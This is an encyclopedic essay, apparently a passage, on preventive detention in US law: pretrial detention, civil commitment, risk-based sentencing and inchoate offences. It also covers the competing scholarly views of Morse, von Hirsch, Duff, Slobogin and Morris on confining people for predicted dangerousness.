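# Judging people by predicted dangerousness in law

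## What it means to restrict a person for what they might do

A court may imprison a man because a jury found that he robbed a shop, but it may also hold a man because a judge expects him to rob one if freed. Lawyers call the second kind of confinement preventive detention. The state imposes it to prevent expected harm rather than to punish a past offence. In its widest sense the term covers quarantine and the wartime holding of enemy fighters, but much of the legal argument concerns suspected and convicted offenders.

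Punishment in the ordinary sense rests on desert, which means what a person deserves for what they have culpably done. A robber deserves a sentence that fits the robbery, but nothing yet for robberies they might commit later. Preventive detention aims at incapacitation, which means preventing offences by making a person physically unable to commit them, usually by confinement. A prison sentence also incapacitates while it lasts, so confinement can serve both aims. But punishment requires a court to find that the person culpably committed an offence, whereas preventive detention requires it to find a risk that they will commit one.

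A court that forecasts a robbery attributes a disposition to the person, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way if the occasion arises. Philosophers often explain the idea with a fragile glass, which would shatter if someone struck it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), no actual behaviour seems necessary for an object to have its dispositions, so the glass is fragile even if nobody strikes it. If the glass is wrapped in packing, a blow will not break it. Some philosophers hold that the wrapped glass is still disposed to break when struck and that the packing only masks this. Others hold that it is now disposed to break only when struck without the packing. The same question arises in law about a prisoner behind a wall or a patient who takes his medication, since their good behaviour may be due entirely to the wall or the medication.

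### Four legal settings

Pretrial detention confines people who have been charged but not convicted. In US federal courts, it is governed by the Bail Reform Act of 1984, now part of the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024). A judge decides, usually after the prosecutor requests detention for one of the kinds of case listed in the Act, such as a crime of violence or a serious drug charge. The judge must first consider release, if necessary on conditions such as a curfew or a ban on firearms, and can order detention only if no condition or combination of conditions will reasonably assure the defendant's appearance in court and the safety of other people. The facts behind a finding of danger need clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and the criminal trial's "beyond a reasonable doubt". For some charges, the judge must presume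 that no conditions will suffice unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. This applies, for example, if the judge finds probable cause to believe that the defendant committed a federal drug offence with a maximum sentence of ten years or more. Congress added that nothing in the section limits the presumption of innocence. The detention ends with the trial, which under the U.S. Code's *Persons detained or designated as being of high risk* (2020) must start within ninety days, though some delays do not count. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *United States v. Salerno* (1987).

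Civil commitment is court-ordered confinement outside the criminal process, usually on grounds of mental disorder and danger. Many US states use it to keep some sex offenders in custody after their prison terms end, usually under the statutory label "sexually violent predator". The Supreme Court upheld Kansas's statute in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). *Civil commitment of sexually violent predators*, from the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, limits the label to a person who has been charged with or convicted of a sexually violent offence, has a mental abnormality or personality disorder that makes repeat acts of sexual violence likely, and has serious difficulty controlling the dangerous behaviour. A judge or a unanimous jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt that the person meets this definition. The companion section, *Determination that person is a sexually violent predator*, sets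 no end date for the confinement. The state holds the person until the disorder has changed so much that he is "safe to be at large".

Congress created a similar power over federal prisoners in 2006. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an official can certify that a prisoner is a "sexually dangerous person", and the certificate alone halts his release until a court rules. The court needs only clear and convincing evidence, a lower standard than Kansas's. If it finds him sexually dangerous, he stays in custody until a state takes responsibility for him or he is no longer dangerous, either outright or under a prescribed course of treatment. Congress thus recognised that a person may be too dangerous to release unconditionally but safe enough to release under treatment.

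Sentencing on risk happens after the prosecutor has proved a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and that conviction gives the judge the power to imprison. The judge then raises or lowers the sentence, within the range the legislature allows, based on a forecast of recidivism (reoffending, usually measured by a new arrest or conviction within a set period). Federal law lists protecting the public from the defendant's further crimes among the purposes of a sentence. Where the law leaves the release date open, a parole board makes much the same forecast years later. Slobogin (2021) proposes a system of "preventive justice", in which what the offender deserves sets the range and an assessment of risk determines how long the offender serves within it. Because time added for risk looks like any other prison time, sentencing is the setting in which an outsider would find it hardest to tell how much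 of a person's confinement is preventive.

Inchoate offences, such as attempt and conspiracy, are crimes that are complete before the intended harm occurs. They are tried like any other crime. A jury, or a judge sitting alone, convicts on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the offender typically serves a sentence with an end date. The preventive element is in how the law defines the crime. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, defines conspiracy in its section *Criminal Conspiracy*. A person commits the offence by agreeing with someone else that one of them will commit a crime, if his purpose is to bring the crime about. For a crime as serious as robbery, the agreement is enough under the Code, although many states also require some outward step. Alexander and Ferzan argue in *Danger* (2012) that legislatures have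 stretched such offences to reach people who are sane, responsible and dangerous, and that the result is punishment for people who have yet to perform a culpable act.

### The ladder from conduct to prediction

These decisions draw on evidence that varies in how closely it is connected to the harm. Suppose again that the harm is the robbery of a shop. The most direct evidence is the completed robbery. Next is an attempt, in which the man walks in with a gun and the police arrest him at the counter. Preparation, such as buying a mask and watching the shop at closing time, is less direct. His criminal record is less direct still. He committed two earlier robberies, for which he has served his sentences, but they were not part of any plan to rob this shop. Group statistics are the least direct. He is young, male and out of work, and people with those features commit robbery more often than people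 without them. He did not choose some of these features, yet Virginia's sentencing guidelines penalised offenders for being under twenty, unmarried, unemployed or male.

The ladder ranks evidence by how close it is to a culpable choice, not by how well it predicts. A man with a long record of robbery may well be more likely to rob someone next year than a first-timer who bought a mask and then lost his nerve. Much of the disagreement in this area is between people who care mainly about desert, and so want evidence from high on the ladder, and people who care mainly about preventing robberies and will take whatever predicts best.

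In practice, judges combine evidence about the alleged offence with evidence about the defendant's past and circumstances. The U.S. Code requires a federal judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial to consider factors including the circumstances of the alleged offence, the strength of the evidence, criminal history, drug and alcohol use, employment, family ties and length of residence in the community. The statute assigns no weights to these factors, so the judge must decide how much a bad record and an unstable life should count when the case on the present charge is weak.

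### Proving an act and proving a disposition

A man accused of robbing a shop on a certain evening can answer with an alibi, but a man judged for his disposition to rob cannot, because a disposition has no date or place. Good behaviour in custody helps him only a little, because custody removes the occasions on which the disposition would have shown itself. If the court detains him, nobody will learn whether he would have offended.

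Courts use looser rules of evidence when they are predicting what a person might do. Criminal courts in the United States generally bar the prosecutor from using a defendant's other crimes to argue that he is the kind of person who would commit this one. In a commitment case, the court has to decide what kind of person he is. Case notes published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes list a 2008 appeal ruling that the state's version of the bar does not apply to commitment proceedings, and a 2009 ruling that earlier crimes are relevant even if they had no sexual element. Federal pretrial detention hearings are looser still, because the criminal rules on admissible evidence do not apply to them at all. Kansas separates the question of guilt from the question of commitment in one unusual case, when a person was never fit to stand trial. The court must first decide beyond a reasonable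 doubt whether he committed the act, using the criminal rules of evidence, and only then may it consider commitment.

A high standard of proof also protects people less here than it seems to. Kansas jurors must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, among other things, that the person's "propensity" for sexual violence is strong enough to make him a menace to others. Because this is a claim about a tendency, a juror could be quite certain of it and still think that the man might never offend again. How sure the court must be is a separate question from how likely the harm must be. Legislatures tend to answer the first with a familiar legal standard and the second with a word such as "likely". *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a mathematical study of the risk tools that US courts use before trial, similarly observes that courts often do not express pretrial findings of danger as explicit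 probabilities.

### How forecasters work, and how they can be wrong

The base rate is the share of a group that would do the predicted harm if left free. A false positive is a person judged dangerous who would not have done the harm. A false negative is a person judged safe who goes on to do it. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of people judged dangerous who would do the harm.

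False negatives are easier to discover than false positives. When a court releases someone who goes on to do harm, there is a victim, and a newspaper may name the judge. But nobody can distinguish a person in custody who would have done no harm from one who would have. Even among people whom courts release, researchers rarely observe the harm itself. Pollanen, for instance, counts arrests for violent felonies before trial, which misses offences the police never trace to anyone and includes arrests of people who did nothing.

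Courts get their forecasts in two main ways. In clinical judgement, a professional examines the person and forms an opinion. In federal commitment cases, for example, the U.S. Code requires the examiner to be a licensed or certified psychiatrist or psychologist, and the person facing commitment may ask for an additional one. The court must ultimately decide whether, because of a serious mental illness, abnormality or disorder, the person would have serious difficulty refraining from sexual violence or child molestation if released. An actuarial tool instead scores a person by fixed rules, using factors statistically linked to reoffending. Many of the tools used before trial simply add up entries in official files, such as earlier convictions, arrests, missed court dates and pending charges. According to Pollanen, such tools assess more than a million US defendants each year.

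A fixed rule gives two people with the same file the same score, and researchers can check it against thousands of past cases. A clinician can take account of something the rule leaves out, such as a stroke that has left the person unable to walk, but the clinician's reasoning is harder to audit. Some evaluators combine the methods, using their judgement to adjust a score. Both methods judge a person by comparison with others, since clinicians also draw on the patients and cases they have met before, even if no one has written the comparison down. The arithmetic that makes rare harms hard to predict, including the limit Pollanen derives for PPV, applies to human judgement as much as to any algorithm.

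### Three views

Legal scholars have defended three main positions on when a forecast can justify taking away a person's liberty. Morse (2011), in *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, defends what he calls desert/disease jurisprudence, under which the state may confine responsible people because they deserve punishment, and people whose disorder undermines their responsibility because they are dangerous. A sane would-be robber therefore stays free until he commits a crime, and Morse accepts that the public will be somewhat less safe as a result. Slobogin's *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003) argues instead that danger can itself justify detention, within limits. The more severe and lengthy the intervention, the more dangerous the person must be, and where detention replaces punishment, he must also be undeterred by the prospect of punishment. Ferzan, in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011),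 draws on the law of self-defence. She argues that a dangerous person who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to stop him, just as an attacker's culpable conduct gives the defender a right to respond. On this view, buying a mask for a robbery might matter a great deal, but being young and unemployed would not be enough to justify restricting someone.

Evidence bears on some of these disagreements, above all how often predictions of violence are right and what people whom experts called dangerous did when courts released them. Other questions are harder to settle with data, such as how probable a robbery must be before a judge may act on it, and whether that threshold changes when the person has not yet had a trial. Morse regards the commitment of sexual predators as "punishment by other means", and the Supreme Court does not. People also disagree about whether a judge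 may lengthen a sentence because of a score based on other people's behaviour, and how early the criminal law may intervene between someone's first thought of a robbery and their arrival at the shop.

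## The view that responsible people may be confined only for what they have done

Morse accepts only two grounds for confinement, desert and disease. Most dangerous people fall under neither, so anyone who shares his view must leave them at liberty. *Neither Desert nor Disease* (Morse, 1999) is about these people. Take a man who has served his sentences for two robberies and will probably commit a third. He deserves no further punishment for those robberies, and he is responsible in the sense that he understands what the law forbids and can act on that understanding, so on Morse's view the state must release him.

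Legislatures have often allowed responsible people to be confined for what they might do. *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons* (von Hirsch, 1972) describes a Maryland law for "defective delinquents". A court could commit a legally sane person after a first conviction, sometimes for a rather minor offence, if it found a dangerous propensity to crime together with "emotional unbalance" or "intellectual deficiency". The law used the language of illness for these people, although Maryland still held them responsible enough to punish. Their confinement was indefinite and could last for life.

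The legal scholar Michael Corrado states Morse's division as two rules, quoted in full in *The Preventive State*, Law & Liberty's review of his book *Presumed Dangerous*. Under these rules, responsible people face only punishment and the threat of it, "regardless of how dangerous they may be". The rules also do not allow a person to be both punished and committed over the same acts, since punishment presupposes that he was responsible and commitment presupposes that he was not.

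The US Supreme Court came close to adopting this view in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). A court had acquitted Foucha of burglary and a firearms charge by reason of insanity, because drugs had left him unaware of what he was doing. By 1988 his hospital thought him sane and recommended release. Two doctors agreed that he was sane but would not certify that he was no longer dangerous, so the trial court kept him confined. In *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey*, Corrado (1996) treats the case as a perfect test because Foucha was sane, possibly dangerous and convicted of nothing. The Supreme Court struck down the Louisiana statute, saying that the state could not punish a man it had not convicted. Corrado finds no clear principle in the ruling. The justices did not overrule *Salerno*, and Justice O'Connor, who agreed with the result, accepted that a state might abolish the insanity defence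 altogether. Such a state could convict someone like Foucha and hold him for his full sentence, even if he recovered long before it ended.

### The argument from autonomy

Until the robber acts, he can still decide not to, whatever the forecast. The criminal law depends on this capacity. People can find out in advance what is forbidden and what the penalty is, and the decision is left to them. A state that detains the robber on a forecast takes that decision away from him because it expects him to decide badly. That may be the right way to treat a deluded man who cannot respond to warnings, but the robber can respond to them, and detention treats him as if he could not. Morse says that pure preventive detention, which rests on danger alone, treats such a person as a "wild beast".

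Corrado agrees that human freedom is the obstacle to preventive detention, but he denies that this is self-evident, since many people have thought hard about the question without seeing it. States routinely restrict innocent people through taxes, military service and quarantine. Quarantine is the difficult case for Morse's side because it confines competent adults to protect others. A defender can answer that an infected man endangers people whatever he decides, so isolating him assumes nothing about his choices, whereas a robber endangers people only by choosing to. This answer is weaker when the infected man could protect others by staying at home but officials lock him up because they doubt that he will.

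Predicting what someone will choose also does not imply that they cannot choose otherwise. A woman may be certain that her husband will refuse a bribe without supposing that he is unable to take one. Von Hirsch avoids this difficulty with a version of the argument, borrowed from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that does not depend on what detention implies about the person detained. If the state punishes only voluntary acts, people know in advance what will deprive them of their liberty, and they can arrange their lives to keep it. Under preventive confinement, a person's liberty depends on how officials judge his propensities. He can hardly foresee that judgement or do much to change it by behaving well.

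This version also does not need a theory of free will. Von Hirsch follows another legal scholar, Herbert Packer, who held that the law treats conduct as freely willed because people live better under such a law, whether or not they have free will. Determinists therefore cannot refute the argument by denying free will, but it now rests on a value that other values can outweigh. Von Hirsch grants that confining people only for what they have done carries a risk of crime, as free speech carries a risk of incitement and free assembly a risk of riot. He thinks the freedom is worth the risk in all three cases, but he does not say how many crimes would be too many.

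Von Hirsch's most effective argument is a thought experiment. Suppose that the state could forecast serious crime about as reliably as courts now establish guilt, and that it confined anyone forecast to commit one, including people with clean records. Von Hirsch expects readers to reject that scheme, both for its effect on liberty and because a government could misuse it. Small changes in the data or the equations could bias the forecasts against a racial or political group, and few voters or judges would be able to tell. He then asks what difference it makes to apply the scheme only to people with a conviction, who have already served their punishment. If the forecasts are good, some people with no record will be more dangerous than these former offenders. The conviction therefore seems to add nothing, and anyone who accepts detention after a sentence but rejects the wider scheme has to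 explain why. Ferzan and the philosopher Alec Walen have tried to do so by arguing that a person can lose some of his protection through his own conduct.

The presumption of innocence usually concerns the trial, where the prosecution has to prove guilt. In *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* (2013), the philosopher of criminal law Antony Duff extends it beyond the courtroom and grounds it in the civic trust that citizens owe each other and the state owes them. People pass strangers in the street without asking for proof that they are harmless, and Duff thinks the state should treat its citizens similarly. A person who has finished his sentence regains his claim to this treatment. On Duff's account, officials may properly coerce a responsible person only once he embarks on a criminal enterprise. The presumption governs how officials treat people, not what they believe, so a detective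 may privately expect the worst of a robber who has served his sentence but must still leave him alone. Duff's *A Criminal Law for Citizens* takes a similar view of criminal law as a whole, describing it as law that citizens impose on themselves, with trials and punishments that address people with the respect due to citizens.

Any presumption can be defeated, however, so the dispute is over what may defeat this one. Duff holds that only conduct may defeat it. Trust between people does not obviously work that way. Someone who learns from a reliable source that a friend is planning to rob him will stop trusting the friend before the robbery begins.

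### False positives and wrongful convictions

The arguments so far would apply even if forecasts were excellent, but von Hirsch also objects that they are inaccurate. He cites a projection for young offenders in California that implied eight people would be wrongly identified as violent for every one correctly identified. A supporter of preventive confinement has to argue that the crimes prevented justify the mistaken confinements. Von Hirsch doubts that they do, but his main point is that nobody should weigh one against the other. Courts do not do this at trial. They keep a high standard of proof even though a lower one might convict many more guilty people and only a few more innocent ones. He quotes the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, who wrote that settling on a tolerable ratio "puts an explicit price on an innocent man's liberty".

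Von Hirsch then compares two ways of wronging a robber who has served the maximum term. In the first, the state keeps him in prison for a past murder that he did not commit, and everyone objects. In the second, the state keeps him there to prevent a future murder that he would never commit. In both cases he loses the same years among the same sort of companions, and his neighbours will think of him in much the same way. Von Hirsch sees no reason to tolerate the second and not the first. Calling the second confinement a precaution does not help, because the reason for the precaution was that he would otherwise harm someone, and he would not have.

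Critics reply that every system of restraint, including the criminal trial, makes mistakes, so a system cannot be unacceptable merely because it is known to confine some people wrongly. Tribe answered that proof beyond a reasonable doubt comes as close to certainty as human knowledge allows, and that a court insisting on it takes no deliberate risk with an innocent person. This fairly describes what trials aim at, but the difference between a good verdict and a very good forecast is still one of degree. Von Hirsch more or less concedes this when he imagines forecasts no worse than verdicts and rests his case against them on choice and the danger of abuse. The comparison with wrongful conviction is therefore a strong argument against forecasts that are usually wrong, but it weakens as they improve. Von Hirsch also admits that little evidence exists on how often courts convict the innocent,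 a figure he needs for the comparison.

The two kinds of mistake may also differ because whether a man would have robbed a shop is less definite than whether he did. Von Hirsch himself supplies the reason when he notes that violence depends heavily on the situation, including what the victim and any bystanders do. Of two equally hot-tempered men, only one may meet the wrong person in a bar. A supporter of detention could say that both men were dangerous, as a glass is fragile whether or not anyone drops it, and that the state held both for a danger they really posed. On this view, the man who never met that person is not innocent in the way that a wrongly convicted man is. But the more the danger depends on being in the bar, the weaker the case for locking the man up and the stronger the case for keeping him out of the bar.

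Von Hirsch expects mistaken confinements to become more common once a system is running. The public notices only mistaken releases, so a careful official keeps harmless prisoners confined along with dangerous ones. Each crime by a released prisoner then becomes an argument for confining more people.

### Prevention inside the sentence

A legislature can avoid most of these objections on paper by calling the extra years punishment. Von Hirsch considers a law under which ordinary robbers serve up to a fixed maximum while those judged dangerous may serve life, all of it as punishment for the robbery. He finds this unjust because life is too severe a sentence for robbery and because two equally guilty robbers receive very different terms. More accurate predictions would remove neither injustice, because a court can punish a robber only for the robbery.

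Paul Robinson, a criminal law scholar, argued in 2001 that American legislatures had for decades been confining people for crimes they might commit, without admitting it. "Three strikes" laws allowed life sentences for repeat offenders, and sentencing guidelines added time for a criminal record because people with records were thought more likely to offend again. Lawmakers defended these measures as protection from dangerous people but still called the result justice. Robinson held that the state can restrain people because they are dangerous, but that the idea of punishing them for it is confused.

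Robinson thinks that disguising preventive detention as punishment makes both work worse. Sentences stop matching what people deserve, which in the long run weakens the criminal law's power to control crime. The criminal courts are also a poor and expensive system of prevention, because a judge who adds ten years for dangerousness has to guess at sentencing how dangerous the man will be a decade later. If he becomes harmless in the third year, the sentence still continues. Robinson would therefore separate punishment from prevention. Criminal courts would impose what the offender deserves, and a state that wanted to hold him longer would have to say so and use criteria and procedures designed for prevention.

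Morse can accept this diagnosis but not the proposed remedy, which would allow the state to detain responsible people for their dangerousness as long as it did so openly. Von Hirsch had considered a similar scheme in 1972, in which an offender who had finished his prison term would be held in a separate facility, as pleasant as confinement allows, until he was no longer dangerous. He rejected it. He also rejected a version with compulsory treatment, because the state would be treating a sane man against his will solely on the basis of a prediction. Even so, by his standards, an open scheme would have some advantages over letting judges quietly add years to sentences, which meets none of his minimum requirements. He thought the law must define which future crimes count and how likely they must be, and the state must check its predictions against results and pay for experts who can challenge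 the state's experts.

Law & Liberty describes a puzzle from Corrado in which three statements each sound right but cannot all be true: justice limits punishment to what is deserved, detention after a sentence ends is permissible, and such detention is punishment. Morse rejects the claim that it is permissible. Robinson and the Supreme Court deny that it has to be punishment, though Robinson would want its conditions and procedures to be non-punitive.

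### A prisoner who says he will kill

Suppose a prisoner with a month left to serve tells the prison psychologist that he will kill his former business partner when he gets out. He is sane and calm, he has told his brother the same thing, and everyone who knows him believes him. The argument from false positives is weak here, because this forecast is about as reliable as forecasts get. Duff's presumption is also harder to defend, although the man has not yet begun to act. The case for releasing him therefore rests mainly on autonomy, because he can still change his mind. Packer thought the law should fix a point of no return and leave people free until they reach it.

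A critic can reply that taking a man at his word when he announces a considered decision seems a better way of treating him as a rational agent than assuming that he may not mean it.

Morse's limits still allow the state to act. If the man sent his threat to the partner, that is a crime in many jurisdictions, and a court there can punish him for it. The police can warn the partner, watch the man after his release and arrest him once he has gone far enough for an attempt. These measures might well work, but the partner, who had no say in the matter, bears the risk that they won't. The loss of public safety that Morse accepts is harder to defend when the likely victim is one known person than when the risk is spread across a population.

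Some retributivists would relax the requirement of culpability here if the stakes were high enough. To limit this exception, they have to say how high the stakes must be and how probable the killing, which are the questions Slobogin's approach starts from. There is also a practical argument for refusing the exception, since prisoners would soon learn not to tell psychologists their plans. But that argument is about consequences, and it would not apply if the state found out some other way. A consistent defender of the view has to say that the state should release this man, even if he then kills.

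Morse (2004), in *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders*, concluded that pure preventive detention violates fundamental American assumptions about liberty. But he predicted that the practice would continue and be considered constitutional, and he also set out the case for it.

### Longer sentences and new crimes

Defenders of the view want to shrink the gap by lawful means, and one way is to punish repeat offenders more severely on the ground that they deserve it. Von Hirsch allows that persistent offending might show greater culpability, so that a second robbery would deserve a longer sentence than a first. If everyone convicted of a second robbery receives the increase, nobody has to predict what any particular robber will do, although the extra years will prevent some robberies. But if the judge gives it only to second-time robbers who look dangerous, the increase is based on prediction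 rather than desert.

Prediction can also enter earlier, when a legislature sets long terms for all second robberies to keep repeat robbers off the streets. The legislature has then based the length of the sentence on danger, even though no judge makes a forecast. Desert is a weak defence against this, because nobody can say exactly how many years a robbery deserves. Hart thought that common sense supplied only a rough scale, enough to tell a parking offence from a homicide. The courts have occasionally enforced such a scale. In *Weems v. United States* (1910), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished the falsifying of official records with twelve to twenty years of hard labour. But Morse's *Fear of Danger, Flight from Culpability* (1998) reads a later decision, *Montana v. Egelhoff*, as implying that states have wide authority to punish people more harshly than they deserve.

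The other way is to create new crimes of endangerment. A driver who knows he has seizures and drives anyway is culpable even before he hits anyone. A legislature might reason that a man who knows he is likely to attack people, and takes no steps to prevent it, is culpable in the same way. But the violent man can choose not to attack anyone, whereas the driver cannot choose not to have a seizure and can act responsibly only by not driving. If the violent man is responsible for his choices, as he is under this theory, he has not yet failed to act responsibly just by going out with a bad temper. A jury would also have to predict whether he would attack someone, and the new crime was meant to replace such predictions.

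Crimes that require an outward step, such as buying a weapon intending to use it, fit the view better, because the court has an act and an intention to judge. They fit less well the further the act is from the harm. Ferzan's *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* describes the result as a Catch-22. If the state uses criminal law against a responsible and dangerous person, it may be punishing conduct that comes too early to deserve punishment. If it uses civil law, it appears to be avoiding the protections a criminal defendant would have. Morse examined proposals to stretch desert far enough to cover dangerous people and called the attempt "a circle that cannot be squared".

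## The view that danger alone can justify restriction

People who think that danger can justify detention start from cases like that of a prisoner who means to kill a former business partner. The partner has done nothing to deserve death, and the prisoner has not yet done anything to deserve more time in prison, so we cannot choose between them by asking what each deserves. Supporters of this view argue that the state owes likely victims protection, and that a state which never detains anyone on a forecast is still choosing who is harmed.

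Defenders of this view also point out that officials already act on forecasts. Miller and Morris argue in *Predictions of Dangerousness* (1987) that a police officer called to a quarrel between a husband and wife would fail in his duty if he did not consider how likely the husband is to hurt her without an arrest. They conclude that because officials will make predictions anyway, the law should decide where and how they may use them. But an arrest lasts hours and a sentence can last decades, so the example is weaker support for basing sentences on predictions. In most of his work, Slobogin tries to establish what more the state must show as the restriction grows.

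### Four objections and a limit drawn from each

Slobogin's 2003 article answers four objections to preventive detention: that predictions are unreliable, that such detention is punishment in disguise, that it violates the principle of legality, and that it dehumanises people. He thinks none of them justifies a complete ban, but he derives a limit on preventive detention from each. He later set out these limits as seven principles in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011).

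Slobogin answers the charge of unreliability as von Hirsch's critics do, by pointing out that criminal trials go wrong too, especially in judging how culpable a defendant was. Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, replies with a puzzle from the legal scholar Charles Nesson. A distant witness sees twenty-five identically dressed prisoners in a yard with a guard. One hides in a shed while the other twenty-four kill the guard, then rejoins them. If the state charges one of the twenty-five, the chance that he is guilty is 96 per cent, yet none of the evidence is about him in particular. Meyerson argues that courts would not accept such evidence of guilt, and that forecasts based on group membership have the same form, however sound the statistics. This is a strong objection to a score built from age and criminal record, but a weaker one to a forecast based on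 what a man has said he will do, which is evidence about him. Slobogin concedes something to the objection by restricting the kinds of prediction the state may use.

He responds to the charge of disguised punishment by tying detention to its purpose. He relies on *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), which concerned the prolonged detention of a man permanently unfit to stand trial. The Supreme Court held that the nature and duration of a commitment must bear some reasonable relation to its purpose. If the purpose is prevention, the state has no reason to keep holding someone who is no longer dangerous.

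Legality is the principle that the law must say in advance, and fairly precisely, what exposes a person to state coercion. Slobogin takes it to require an act. Even if officials know that a man is a psychopath and belongs to a gang committed to defending its territory, and are nearly certain that he will soon be violent, they may not detain him until he commits a crime or does something that plainly leads to one. Age, sex and poverty also predict crime, but people cannot easily escape them, and detaining people on such grounds would pressure even law-abiding citizens to avoid harmless situations that correlate with risk. The act requirement limits when the state may detain the man, but the reason for detaining him is still the harm he is likely to do.

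The dehumanisation objection is the closest to Morse's. Slobogin answers it by allowing detention to replace punishment only for people who are "undeterrable". He defines these as people who are characteristically unaware that their conduct is criminal, or characteristically willing to commit crimes despite certain and significant punishment. He argues that such people either lack autonomy or have shown a settled willingness to misuse it, and that their autonomy doesn't deserve respect in either case. His claim about people who misuse their autonomy is hard to accept, because Morse values the capacity to choose, and someone who reliably chooses badly still has that capacity.

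### The seven principles applied to a robber

Suppose a man imprisoned for armed robbery has served his minimum term, and the state wants to keep him in prison because it expects him to rob again.

The legality principle allows detention only after a crime or imminently risky conduct, and it requires the law to define in advance both the conduct that permits detention and the harm to be prevented. The robbery conviction meets the requirement of a crime, but the law must also specify which future offences detention is meant to prevent.

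Under the risk-proportionality principle, the state must prove a probability and magnitude of harm proportionate to the length and nature of the intervention. Slobogin sets the scale by starting with police stops. Surveyed federal judges put the "reasonable suspicion" needed for a stop at roughly 20 to 30 per cent, and on his reading of the case law, that justifies holding someone in the street for no more than twenty minutes. Incarceration should then require a probability of perhaps 50 per cent, and longer confinement progressively more. To confine the robber, the state would have to prove at least an even chance that he will commit another serious crime, and a higher probability each time it wanted to extend his stay. Proving that he will almost certainly shoplift would not be enough, because the harm is too minor.

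These percentages mean little without a time period. A man with an even chance of committing a robbery within a month is far more dangerous than one with an even chance within ten years. The street stop is also an odd benchmark, because the officer can usually find out within minutes whether the suspicion was right, whereas prison officials learn very little about what inmates would have done outside.

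The least-drastic-means principle requires the state to use the least invasive method that will achieve its preventive aim. If a man robs shops to pay for heroin, and drug treatment with an ankle monitor would protect the public adequately, the state must release him on those terms. If treatment in prison would shorten his stay and he is willing, the state must provide it.

The fourth principle, criminal justice primacy, limits separate systems of preventive detention to people whom even a significant prospect of serious punishment is unlikely to affect. A robber who wears a mask and runs from the police presumably does respond to that prospect, so the state may not transfer him to a civil institution for dangerous people when his sentence ends. Morse would also release him then, but he and Slobogin disagree about the sentence itself, which Slobogin would allow to be longer for a dangerous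 robber than for a harmless one.

Under Slobogin's rules of evidence, the state may prove risk only with probability estimates from actuarial tools or, where none are available, with previous antisocial conduct. The robber may answer with a clinician's opinion, and the prosecutor may call a clinician only if the robber has done so. Slobogin justifies this imbalance by citing research in which clinical predictions of violence were less accurate than actuarial ones but swayed judges and juries more. The rules work awkwardly if a tool gives a low score to the prisoner who says he will kill. The state would apparently have to rely on the score, although his own words are much better evidence.

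Finally, the state must regularly review the robber's risk and its plan for managing it. He must have a voice in the process, and prison officials or other parts of the executive must not dominate it.

The 2003 article also contains a consistency principle, which uses the levels of danger implicit in existing crimes as a reference point for detention. Slobogin noticed that the principle can also cast doubt on the crimes themselves, because some possession offences, vagrancy and reckless endangerment may punish people who pose too little danger to justify state intervention.

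### Desert sets a range and risk the release date

Norval Morris, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave this approach to sentencing its best-known form in *The Future of Imprisonment* (1974). He thought that what an offender deserves is too imprecise to determine a single correct sentence, but precise enough to rule some out as too harsh or too lenient. Within those limits all sentences are "not undeserved", and the court may choose among them for other reasons, including public safety. Legal scholars call this limiting retributivism. Morris added a principle of parsimony, that punishment should be no more severe than its purposes require.

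Miller and Morris give three rules for using predictions within such limits. A forecast may never justify punishment beyond what the offender would deserve without it. Within that limit, the forecast may influence the sentence. But reliable evidence must show that the offender belongs to a group with a substantially higher rate of violence than other offenders with closely similar crimes and records. So a prosecutor could not ask for extra years merely because robbers in general often reoffend.

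They think courts and other officials should take the prediction into account even if the state had to detain three people to prevent one violent crime. This one-in-three chance is lower than Slobogin's even chance, but it applies only to time that the offender's crime already justifies. The two harmless people in each group of three still lose more liberty than equally guilty offenders who are predicted to be less dangerous, though no more than they could have deserved. Von Hirsch's comparison with the wrongly convicted man is therefore a weaker objection here than it is to detention after a sentence.

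Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, keeps the limits but changes who decides how long an offender serves within them. Morris wanted the judge to fix the sentence at the start, partly because behaviour in prison is a poor guide to behaviour outside. Under Slobogin's scheme, the judge selects only a range, and a parole board made up mainly of risk experts later decides when to release the offender. He suggests ranges of ten to thirty years for aggravated murder, three to ten for rape, armed robbery and lesser intentional killings, one to five for crimes such as aggravated assault, one to three for burglary, and up to a year for a typical small drug sale. For many of the lesser crimes, the offender could serve the term outside prison.

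Under this scheme, an armed robber would leave prison after three years unless a risk tool rated him at high risk of violent crime. Even then, the board would have to consider whether supervision in the community would be enough, and it would need stronger evidence of danger the longer it held him. After ten years the state would have to release him, whatever his score. Slobogin expects the scheme to reduce the prison population, because most prisoners would leave after the minimum term. He cites an estimate, from an audit of three states' prison populations, that about half the prisoners would go free if danger were the only reason to hold them.

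The ranges are wide because Slobogin doubts that anyone can measure desert precisely. He and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein asked people to choose punishments for twelve crimes. For the theft of a pie, the answers ran from nothing to four years. For a death caused by escaped pit bulls, the owner's punishment ran from one day to the death penalty, even after the researchers had discarded the most extreme answers. By contrast, von Hirsch and the criminal law scholar Andrew Ashworth would let sentences for equally serious crimes vary by only about 5 to 10 per cent, and never for preventive reasons.

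The survey shows that people disagree about how much punishment a crime deserves, but this doesn't resolve von Hirsch's objection to unequal prison terms for equally guilty robbers. Under this scheme, one might serve three years and the other ten. Slobogin replies that the law should treat people alike when their risk is alike, but that assumes risk should determine the sentence, which is the point in dispute.

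### The quarantine argument

Morris's approach and Slobogin's sentencing scheme both require a conviction first. Defenders of a broader power to detain appeal to quarantine, which is the difficult case for Morse's side. They argue that if the state may isolate a blameless carrier of a deadly disease to protect others, it may also isolate a dangerous person, whether or not he deserves it.

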